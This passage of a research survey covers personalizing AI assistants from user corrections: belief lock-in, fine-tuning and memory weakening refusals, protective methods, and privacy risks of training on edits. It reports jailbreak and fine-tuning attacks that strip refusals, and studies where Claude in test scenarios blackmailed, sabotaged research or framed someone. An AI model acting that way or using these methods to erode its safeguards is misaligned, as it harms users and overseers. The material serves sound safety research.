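Suppose a user deletes the greeting from an email the assistant drafted to their sister. The assistant concludes that the user dislikes greetings and stops writing them. Later drafts contain no greetings to keep or delete, so the system can't learn from the log that the preference applied only to family. If the system also treats an unedited draft as approved, each new email seems to confirm the mistake. The assistant's past conclusions shape its drafts, and so determine which corrections the user can make.

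Beliefs can become entrenched in a similar way. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who share one AI system. The AI learns from their beliefs and repeats the combined result, which they mistake for independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier opinions. In this model the group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 people, weights of 0.11 are enough, since 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 is 1.21.

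Qiu and colleagues warn that personalization only shrinks the echo chamber to a single user. But by their formula, a single user is much harder to trap, because λ₁λ₂ alone must exceed 1. That requires either the assistant or the user to trust the other more than itself. An assistant trained to adopt its user's opinions might meet that condition. Their mathematical model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI has from other sources, both of which would work against entrenchment.

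The team looked for signs of the loop in WildChat and found that the range of ideas in users' messages fell and stayed lower after some new GPT versions came out. In other cases it increased. Many things besides feedback change when a company releases a model, so this is weak evidence for the loop.

How much entrenchment matters depends on what the assistant has learned:

- **A harmless taste.** If the assistant wrongly leaves out greetings, the user loses little and can notice the mistake at any time.
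- **A false belief.** More feedback from a user who dates the Moon landing to 1968 only strengthens the error, so the correction has to come from an outside source.
- **A prejudice.** A landlord might keep rewriting friendly replies as curt ones when an applicant has a foreign name, until the assistant writes curt replies unprompted. The applicants bear the cost, and they never get to rate the drafts.
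- **A self-harming habit.** Someone who works through the night might delete the breaks and the bedtime from every daily plan. The cost falls on the user, who may later regret what the assistant learned.

We lack direct evidence that personal training entrenches any of these over months. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest relevant experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

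People who used the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The study shows that repeated flattery can change people, but the AI started every conversation afresh and learned nothing about them, so whether those changes would in turn alter an assistant remains untested. Testing this would require comparing an assistant that learns from its users with one that doesn't, and following both groups of users for much longer.

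### Deferring to users and setting limits

There are good reasons to give people what they choose. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual alternative is a default based on feedback from typically fewer than 100 crowdworkers, who follow instructions from a few developers. An assistant with such a default may describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. Personalization can accommodate different values, serve people who write in dialects that current models handle badly, and give users control over a tool they depend on. Sharma and colleagues add that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower that user, even if its developers mean well.

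The case for limits starts from the fact that users may not endorse on reflection the choices they make in the moment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of the AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Kirk and colleagues also warn that personalization can strengthen existing biases, create dependence and divide society.

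One proposal has three levels of control. The law forbids some uses for everyone, such as generating incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits on harmful or disputed material. Users can choose everything else, including the style and reading level of responses.

This settles the greeting easily, but the other cases are harder. A company can justify refusing to learn the landlord's prejudice because it harms people who had no say. For the night worker, the question is which of the user's preferences should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests judging what happened by the preferences a person has at the end, and tolerating only a limited amount of later dissatisfaction. This test would catch an action that the user comes to regret. But an assistant could still pass it after gradually persuading the user to stop caring about sleep, since the assistant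 would have partly shaped the later preferences. The paper acknowledges that the test rests on disputable value judgments.

A reasonable compromise is to defer to users when they can see the consequences and any harm would fall mostly on them. The night worker could then keep the plans without breaks, as long as this was a settled choice and not something the assistant inferred from a few deletions made under a deadline.

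### Delayed ratings, expiring preferences and fixed facts

**Delayed ratings** give users time to find out how useful a response was. In the shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happened after each purchase, and the simulated customer saw the result before rating the assistant. The value of customers' decisions then rose during training instead of falling, and satisfaction also rose. The simulation did not depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating no longer raised its ratings. The method also improved both outcomes in an online study with real participants.

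It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but not the effect of a year of flattery. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes BITE, a system that would ask real users about the same response immediately and again later. But the ratings from Claude users with false beliefs suggest that asking later can't help people who never find out they were misled.

**Expiry** removes old preferences from a personal memory, which many systems do badly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested whether assistants would stop using short-term preferences that had lapsed. The best system still relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases and the weakest in 51.4%. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors the researchers examined. *TransMem* (2026) tries to solve this by recording each change of preference, so the system can distinguish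 a current preference from the one it replaced. It had the best overall scores in two tests of personal memory.

Letting stored preferences expire works when users change their preferences and say so. It does little against entrenchment, because an assistant that acts on a preference every day also collects new "evidence" for it every day. A system could count only evidence that the user volunteers, or it could occasionally test a preference, for example by adding a greeting to an email to see whether a user who used to delete greetings still does.

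**Personalizing style but not facts** would let the landlord get short emails while every user gets the same date for the Moon landing. *PersonaDual* (2026) trains one model to choose between objective and personalized reasoning, depending on the question. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that a user's history can distort answers to factual questions, and that simulated users learn facts less accurately from a personalized model. Its method, FPPS, corrects these answers as the model produces them and keeps personalization where it is appropriate.

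It is unclear how much of the problem this would solve. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on difficult philosophy and law questions. When the user stated an opinion, average accuracy fell by 14 to 15 points without personal information and by 15 to 16 points with it. The stated opinion caused almost all of the drop, and the assistant would still see that opinion if it ignored the user's profile.

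Style and substance are also hard to separate. A preference for a supportive tone can become a preference for agreement, as it did in the grading instructions for supportiveness. After a user deletes the medicine warning, an assistant that personalized only style could shorten the next such warning to one line, but it would have to recognize that omitting it changes what the note's reader learns about the danger.

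## Whether personal tuning weakens refusals and other safety behavior

Experiments suggest that personalizing an assistant can weaken its refusals in two ways, even when the user's corrections are unrelated to safety, such as teaching it to leave out greetings. Training on harmless examples can change the weights that produce refusals. Storing notes about a user in memory doesn't change the weights, but even truthful and harmless notes can make a dangerous request look innocent.

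Most of these experiments measure the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Papers often call it the attack success rate.

### Training on harmless examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and used GPT-4 to score the harm in each response from 1 to 5.

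Training on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. Training on ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience to the user first, also removed most refusals. Ordinary training data, including the public Alpaca and Dolly collections of everyday requests and answers, weakened refusals in both models tested, though by less.

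The obedience examples are the most troubling for anyone who trains on corrections, because a user who keeps complaining that the assistant argues or asks too many questions may be teaching it to be obedient in much the same way.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on examples from Alpaca for five passes through the data. They tested refusals with HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests developed from the 2023 study. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25%.

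| Model and what training changed | Harmful-response rate before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, adapter only | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, adapter only | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

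The highest rates of answering harmful requests came from training that also damaged general ability. After all its weights were trained on 5,000 examples, Llama scored little better than chance on MMLU, and no provider would release such a model. The adapter results matter more for personal tuning. Training adapters on 100 examples did no harm, but after 5,000, Llama answered almost half of the harmful requests while its MMLU score had fallen by only three points. A provider that tested only general ability could easily miss the change. An assistant that learned from 30 exchanges a day would reach 5,000 examples in less than six months.

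Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. After training on about 10,000 refusals, one copy of Llama answered none of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share it answered to 59.6%. Fine-tuning only an adapter raised it to 11.0%, higher than the 2.4% for the copy without the extra refusals.

Neither Alpaca nor Dolly is a log of users' corrections, and the other training experiments below didn't use one either. The evidence that personal tuning weakens refusals is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters released between 2023 and 2025.

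Corrections could do less harm than this data. An edited email is mostly the model's own words, so training on it should change the weights less than training on someone else's prose. But corrections could also do more harm, because logs contain complaints about refusals. Such complaints badly distorted Peng and colleagues' reward model until the researchers corrected the labels.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

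Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful but no longer turns that information into a refusal. Their first evidence concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights they computed

F = average of g · gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, a list of how much each weight affects it. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how strongly refusals respond to a small change in the direction that matters most. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, this number rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. The matching number for correct answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

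The team then looked at the point where a response to a harmful request begins. They calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

A positive margin means the model is on course to refuse. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, as it had before training. But the score for words such as those that begin a helpful answer rose higher, so the margin never became positive.

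Copying the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost margin. This is weaker evidence than it seems because very little computation follows the last layer, so copying its output comes close to copying the original model's choice of word.

Better evidence is that the refusals were easy to bring back. When the researchers started each response with words such as "I'm sorry" and let the model continue, the harmful-response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the copy of Llama trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for a copy trained on only 256. A few words can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, so much of that knowledge must have survived.

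A separate analysis also points to the start of the response. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model, token by token, with a safe model and a deliberately unsafe one. The largest shifts toward the unsafe model came in the first few tokens, where the fine-tuned model tended to agree to help instead of opening with a refusal such as "I cannot assist you". Nearly all examples in an everyday dataset begin by helping, which may be why even harmless ones have this effect. Smaller shifts also appeared later in the responses, so the opening is only part of the explanation.

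### Which harmless examples do most damage

Harmless examples differ greatly in how much they weaken refusals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a way to estimate the risk of each one. They trained one copy of a model on safe responses and another on harmful ones, then subtracted the original weights from each. This gave a "safety direction" and a "danger direction", V_safe and V_danger. For each training example, they calculated the change Δ that a single training step would make to the weights. The risk score is

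cos(Δ, V_danger) − cos(Δ, V_safe)

added up over the model's weight matrices. The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. An example with cosines of 0.10 and −0.02 in one matrix would add 0.12 to its score.

The researchers sorted the examples by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking, and trained an adapter on each group. The table shows the harmful-response rates for Dolly.

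| Model | Highest risk | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

With Alpaca, the highest-risk groups produced rates of 30% to 66%, and the lowest-risk groups produced rates of 0.2% to 3.3%. Using an adapter therefore doesn't guarantee safety, even with 1,000 examples. The scores also carried over to larger models. When the team used scores from Qwen3 8B to choose examples for Qwen3 32B, the rates ranged from 2.0% for the safest group to 28.9% for the riskiest.

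Choosing examples well may not be enough when training is aggressive. Guo, Chen and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. Training all of Llama's weights on them still raised the rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. The two teams used different scoring methods, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between their results comes from training and how much from selection.

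Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tracked how models' weights changed during training. Qwen3 8B's weights moved steadily in the danger direction as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Its safety score, a reward model's rating of its responses, at first fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. Llama 3.1's score fell more evenly when it trained on Alpaca. An assistant that trains every night might follow the first pattern and pass its safety tests for weeks before its refusals weakened sharply.

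### Whether the training objective matters

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives, using the same adapter size and the same data from math, engineering, cybersecurity and law for each. They then gave the models harmful requests using five jailbreak prompts, such as one that told the model to play a character without rules.

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objective made little difference. With more training on math, Llama 3.1 8B became most vulnerable under supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the two methods that developers most often use with edits. Two alternatives did better:

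- **ORPO** adds a preference term, much like DPO's, to supervised fine-tuning. After 800,000 tokens, the model had a harmful-response rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the math problems.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an explicit request for some bad behavior to half of the training prompts. The idea is to tie the behavior to the request, so that the model doesn't show it otherwise. The rate was 9.3%, and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

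The objectives differ much less clearly when results are averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training. On math, the averages were 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 9.1% for DPO. On the other three subjects, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. The rejected responses for ORPO and DPO also included unsafe ones, which a log of email edits would rarely contain. On this evidence, the objective matters less than which examples are used.

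Training with a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its original behavior, surprisingly produced the highest average on math, 11.5%. The penalty had a very small weight, so a larger weight might work better.

The KL penalty did help with another kind of drift. The researchers gave the models a questionnaire with statements about manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. After training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of math, models trained with supervised fine-tuning agreed with more of the statements than before, while those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no measurable change. Inoculation prompting did not help.

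### Training for warmth

Many users ask an assistant to be kinder, and training it on examples of kindness can weaken its refusals. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained adapters for four small models on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a public dataset of conversations about feelings. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 40.0% to 75.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 59.7% to 88.3% for Mistral 7B and from 36.7% to 59.0% for SmolLM3 3B. Llama 3.1 8B had answered 94.3% before training, and its share fell slightly.

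Warmth itself may not be the cause. Training on a different set of emotional-support conversations raised the rate for two models and lowered it for the other two. Cheung and Yang suggest that in most warm conversations the assistant also goes along with whatever the user wants, so a model learns both behaviors together.

To separate them, they had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 ordinary chatbot conversations so that the user was blunt and skeptical and the assistant stayed warm while calming the conversation. After training on these conversations, all four models answered fewer harmful requests and responded more warmly. When GPT-4o rewrote only the user's side, refusals improved but most of the added warmth disappeared. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

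The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A program counted any response with a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and an assistant trained to calm people down probably apologizes more. In one of the paper's examples, the model responds to a request for torture instructions by apologizing, saying it doesn't quite understand, and offering to help if the user explains further. The program would count that as a refusal. After a correction for testing four models, the drop in the main jailbreak test compared with ordinary warmth training was statistically significant only for Llama.

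Still, as a precaution, the experiment suggests that training data for a request like "be kinder" should include conversations in which the assistant is kind and also holds to a limit.

### When a memory makes a harmful request look legitimate

Keeping personalization out of the weights avoids all of these problems, but some risks to refusals remain. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a test that compares a model's answers to the same harmful requests with and without memories of the user.

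Each of ten simulated users had a long history of harmless conversations about things like work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored these histories and retrieved three memories for each request. The requests came from existing safety tests and covered eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and dangerous medical advice. For comparison, the models also received the requests with the same instructions but no personal information. An automatic detector classified each response as harmful or harmless.

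| Model | No memory | With memory, across the five systems | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% | 69% to 102% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% | 16% to 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% | 69% to 112% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% | 62% to 158% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% | 138% to 244% |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations, by between 15.8% and 243.7%. The largest relative increases partly reflect low starting points. DeepSeek's 243.7% increase, for example, was 22 percentage points. The rise was usually smallest with Mem0, which stores more abstract summaries than the other systems. For GPT-4o, the rate for self-harm rose from 5% to between 11% and 17%, and the rate for medical requests rose from 8% to between 15% and 20%.

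Guo, Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation". The model infers the reason for a request from its memories of the user, and harmless memories can make a malicious request seem innocent. In their example, an assistant retrieves memories of hiking trips, misinterprets a malicious request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

The best evidence for this account is that the subject of the memories mattered. The team added harmless conversations about irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness, one theme at a time. GPT-4o's harmful-response rate rose mainly for request categories that matched the theme, and stayed about the same or fell for the others. If the extra text had raised the rate regardless of its subject, the rate should have risen in every category.

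In another test, a language model reworded the requests to fit each user's life. Without memories, Qwen3 235B answered about as many of the reworded requests as of the originals, but with memories it answered far more. The increase was largest for Deborah, a simulated user who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It was small for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine. If the same holds for real people, memory especially weakens refusals for some of the users who most need them.

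The researchers also examined how Qwen3 8B represents requests internally. Adding memories moved its representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. This fits their account but doesn't show that the shift caused the answers.

PS-Bench is limited because its users were simulated, each harmful request stood alone, and none of the five models is among today's strongest. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. Newer models may handle memories better, as GPT 5.1 did in the study of sycophancy with real students' histories.

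Using a memory to interpret a request is also often right. But an assistant might wrongly treat a note that justifies omitting a medicine warning as a reason to answer a question about overdoses.

The team's remedy targets that step. Before the model uses the memories, it identifies any that could make the request look legitimate. It keeps all the memories but adds a short reminder to its instructions not to use personal information to excuse a dangerous request. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, whose harmful-response rate without memory was 23.1%. The personalization score measures how well its answers to questions about past conversations match the correct ones.

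| Memory system | Harmful-response rate | With the reminder | Personalization score | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

The reminder barely lowered the personalization score with MemOS and MemU, but lowered it by almost a fifth with A-Mem. The first two rates also ended up lower than with no memory. The reminder must therefore do more than cancel the effect of the memories, and probably makes the model more cautious in general. These scores don't show whether the reminder also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

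### Protecting refusals during training

The easiest way to protect the weights is to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, ten such examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Most scores for general ability held steady, though one model's score on a reading test fell by 10.6 points.

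Too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests, and the general tests would not detect that. The researchers also did not test whether a model keeps a user's preferred style after the repair, though ten examples would probably weaken personalization only slightly. Safety examples also do not fix a bad reward, as the therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues showed.

Filtering removes risky material instead. A provider could drop the examples with the highest risk scores, but it would lose whatever those examples taught about the user. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore filter single tokens. They train one model on harmful text and another on useful text, then score each token as

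log P_harmful(token) − log P_useful(token)

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.50 in the harmful model and 0.10 in the useful one, its score is log 5, or about 1.6. A token with the same probability in both models scores zero. Training then ignores the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.

The next table compares this with other protections for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all the data, so 50% means no improvement.

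| Protection | Preferred for safety (HEx-PHI) | Preferred for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a random 10% of tokens | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| Add safety examples | 64.6% | 50.5% |
| Drop the riskiest 10% of examples | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| Ignore the riskiest 10% of tokens | 87.5% | 68.4% |

Filtering tokens was clearly the best of the four methods. Adding safety examples did no better on this test than ignoring tokens at random, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. But about a fifth of the training data was openly harmful, so the experiment mainly shows that filtering can detect harmful text. A log of email edits would contain much less of it.

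Token filtering could also remove what the user was trying to teach. Li, Liu and colleagues tried ignoring the first five tokens of every response during training, because the loss of refusals is concentrated there. Safety improved but usefulness fell. In an email, those tokens contain the greeting, so a personal assistant trained this way could not learn to leave the greeting out.

A third approach is to limit how far training can move the weights. A small adapter does this, and it protected refusals well after 100 examples but much less after 5,000. A KL penalty does so more directly. Any such limit restricts wanted changes along with unwanted ones, so a user with unusual tastes would get less of what they asked for. Periodically starting again from a fresh adapter, trained on a small selection of the user's best examples, might keep the drift from building up, but it would lose some older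 preferences.

### Testing each adapter

Testing an adapter before use affects the user only if the adapter fails. Ten harmful requests are almost certain to reveal that training has raised the harmful-response rate to 75%, but detecting a rise from 6% to 10% takes several hundred. Testing a million users' adapters that thoroughly would require hundreds of millions of responses after each round of training, so a provider might run a short test every night and a long one every few weeks. If an adapter failed, the provider could restore the previous version or try the ten safety examples.

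The test has to include both the adapter and the personal memory, because each can weaken refusals separately. It should also cover more than refusals, since an assistant that has learned to leave out medicine warnings could refuse every request in HEx-PHI and still write a dangerous note. A provider could ask for notes about pairs of medicines known to interact and check that each note mentions the danger.

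Of the protections for the weights, regular testing combined with a few safety examples seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. Both are simple, and together they should be little burden to the user. Neither has much effect on the memory problem, for which the reminder is more promising.

### Principles that rank above preferences

A provider can also train a model to treat some principles as more important than any user's preferences. Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude and plays a central part in its training. The document ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then the people who use those products (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*). Under such a ranking, a user could change the tone of the model's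 refusals but could not stop it from refusing.

The ranking protects users only if the model still follows it in situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where the model acted as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

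| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data about similar scenarios, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It also gave the best result on a broader test of misbehavior. The quality of the reasoning was essential. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

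In a separate experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

But that later training rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed the model in the same direction. The experiments don't show whether the benefits would survive months of training on one user's corrections. The copy of Llama trained on 10,000 refusals lost most of its protection after training on 100 everyday examples, but those refusals included little explanation of why it should refuse. A next step would be to train one model on bare refusals and another on refusals with reasons, then fine-tune both on the same log of corrections and compare how much protection each keeps.

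Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model then relies less on the character it learned in safety training and more on the fictional AIs in its earlier training data. Users like to give their assistants new names and personalities, and providers could easily test whether this has a similar effect.

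Fixed rules also have drawbacks for personalization. An assistant that must always warn about dangerous combinations of medicines would annoy a user who has already discussed them with a doctor. If the rule included its reason, that users need to know about the danger, the assistant could skip the warning when it has good evidence that the user already knows.

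## Privacy and consent when corrections become training data

A correction often contains more private information than the request that led to it. Suppose a parent asks an assistant for a letter explaining a child's absences from school, and says only that the child has been ill. The assistant writes that the illness was a chest infection. The parent changes this to cystic fibrosis and adds the child's full name. The log now contains the diagnosis and strong evidence that it is correct, because the parent replaced the assistant's guess with it.

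Corrections can reveal private information, as when a programmer replaces a made-up password in a code suggestion with the real one. Jeong and colleagues found that many edits to clinical notes add things the clinician saw or heard outside the recording, so the company that drafted the note receives facts it would not otherwise have.

Training then concentrates on these words. When DPO compares the two versions of the letter, everything before the first change has the same probability in both and cancels out, leaving the diagnosis and the text after it.

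Many corrections also concern someone other than the user. The parent can agree to share the letter, but neither the child nor the relative whose medicines appeared in the earlier example has consented.

### What trained weights can reveal

A model has memorized a passage from its training data if it can reproduce it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that models "do not store text like a database" and don't consult their training data once training is over. This is accurate, but a model's weights can still contain enough information to reproduce some passages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, including people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Some of the passages each appeared in only one training document.

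Later work found that memorization increases with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Users often repeat corrections. If an assistant keeps misspelling a surname, the user supplies the right spelling every week.

**Membership inference** is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can work even if the model never reproduces the record, because training makes a model give higher probabilities to the words in its training examples. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trains an adapter on letters to its patients, anyone who learns that a certain letter was in the training data also learns that its recipient is a patient.

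In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether an adapter reveals its training data despite having so few weights. They trained adapters for three open models on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 or 10,000 examples in each training set. They then applied 15 membership tests to 512 examples from the training set and 512 others.

Tests for whether an example was in the training data were scored by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training example above a randomly chosen example that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For Llama 2 7B, the best test reached 0.765 on news, 0.721 on conversations and 0.775 on medical questions. The most successful tests compared the fine-tuned model with the original, which anyone can download. Without that comparison, the best result on the medical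 questions was 0.689.

An AUC of 0.775 is far from proof that any one record was in the data. But it is an average, and unusual records may be much easier to identify than typical ones. The adapters had also trained for only three passes through their data, and after ten passes the AUC approached 1 in some cases. A personal adapter trains on far fewer examples, possibly many times each, so it could reveal more than these results suggest.

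The tests require access to the adapter's weights, which anyone can get if the adapter is published online. A provider that keeps users' adapters on its own servers and returns only text exposes much less, and Ran and colleagues note that commercial services don't return the information their tests need. The main dangers for a personal adapter are therefore theft, misuse by staff, and sharing it with a group.

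The log of users' corrections can leak directly, not only through a model trained on it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted links to 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users (CNA, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error*, 2026). Protections applied during training would not have prevented this, because the images were stored files.

### Removing identifiers

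The most common protection is to remove whatever identifies the user. A provider can do this in three steps:

1. It separates the record from the user's account and email address.
2. Software searches the text for names, phone numbers, passwords and similar details.
3. The software replaces each one with a placeholder, such as "[NAME]", or discards the record.

Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI and GitHub describe similar measures in less detail.

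Removing identifying details works poorly for corrections because those details are often what the user was correcting. In a parent's letter about their child, software can replace the child's name, but a rare diagnosis and the name of a small school may still identify the child. If the software removes the diagnosis too, little of the correction remains.

Removing the link to an account also makes later deletion harder. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that when users delete their activity, this does not delete chats that human reviewers have already seen, because those chats are no longer connected to an account. Google keeps them for up to three years.

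### Training on the user's device

A provider can avoid collecting corrections by training an adapter on the user's own phone or computer. The device stores the edits, trains the adapter overnight and uses it the next day. This fully protects the user's privacy only if the assistant also runs on the device. If a server wrote the draft, the provider has already received the request, and only the edit can stay private.

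Training on one device also does nothing for other users. **Federated learning** lets many devices improve a shared model while the text stays where it is:

1. The server sends the current model to a group of devices.
2. Each device trains the model briefly on its own user's text.
3. Each device sends back only the resulting change to the weights.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts again with another group.

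The change to the weights can reveal something about the text, so providers can add secure aggregation, which shows the server only the total of the phones' changes. Suppose one phone computes a change of 3 to a weight and another computes a change of 5. They share a secret random number, 7. The first phone adds it and sends 10, while the second subtracts it and sends −2. The server can't tell what either phone computed, but the total is still 8. Real systems do this with many phones and have to handle phones that disconnect halfway.

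Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao et al., 2018) describes an early version. Phones took part in training only while charging, idle and on an unmetered connection. Training used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones and took four to five days. In live use, the model predicted words slightly better than one trained on a server.

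That model had only about 1.4 million weights. Phones can't easily train a model with billions of weights, although they could train a small adapter for one. Next-word prediction is also easier to train on than most corrections, because the word the user types next is always the right answer. To learn from edited emails, software on the phone would have to identify which edits apply beyond a single email, without staff being able to look at examples.

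### Differential privacy

Federated learning controls who sees the text, but the finished model can still memorize it. **Differential privacy** limits how much the model can depend on any one person's data in the first place. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

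Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one entry hardly changes the probability of any result. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If training without the parent's letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that connects the child's name with cystic fibrosis, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million, plus δ. The guarantee also limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, someone who starts out 50% sure that the letter was in the data can become at most 73% sure by studying the model.

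Developers usually achieve this by changing how each training step works:

1. They compute the change to the weights that each entry calls for.
2. They shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
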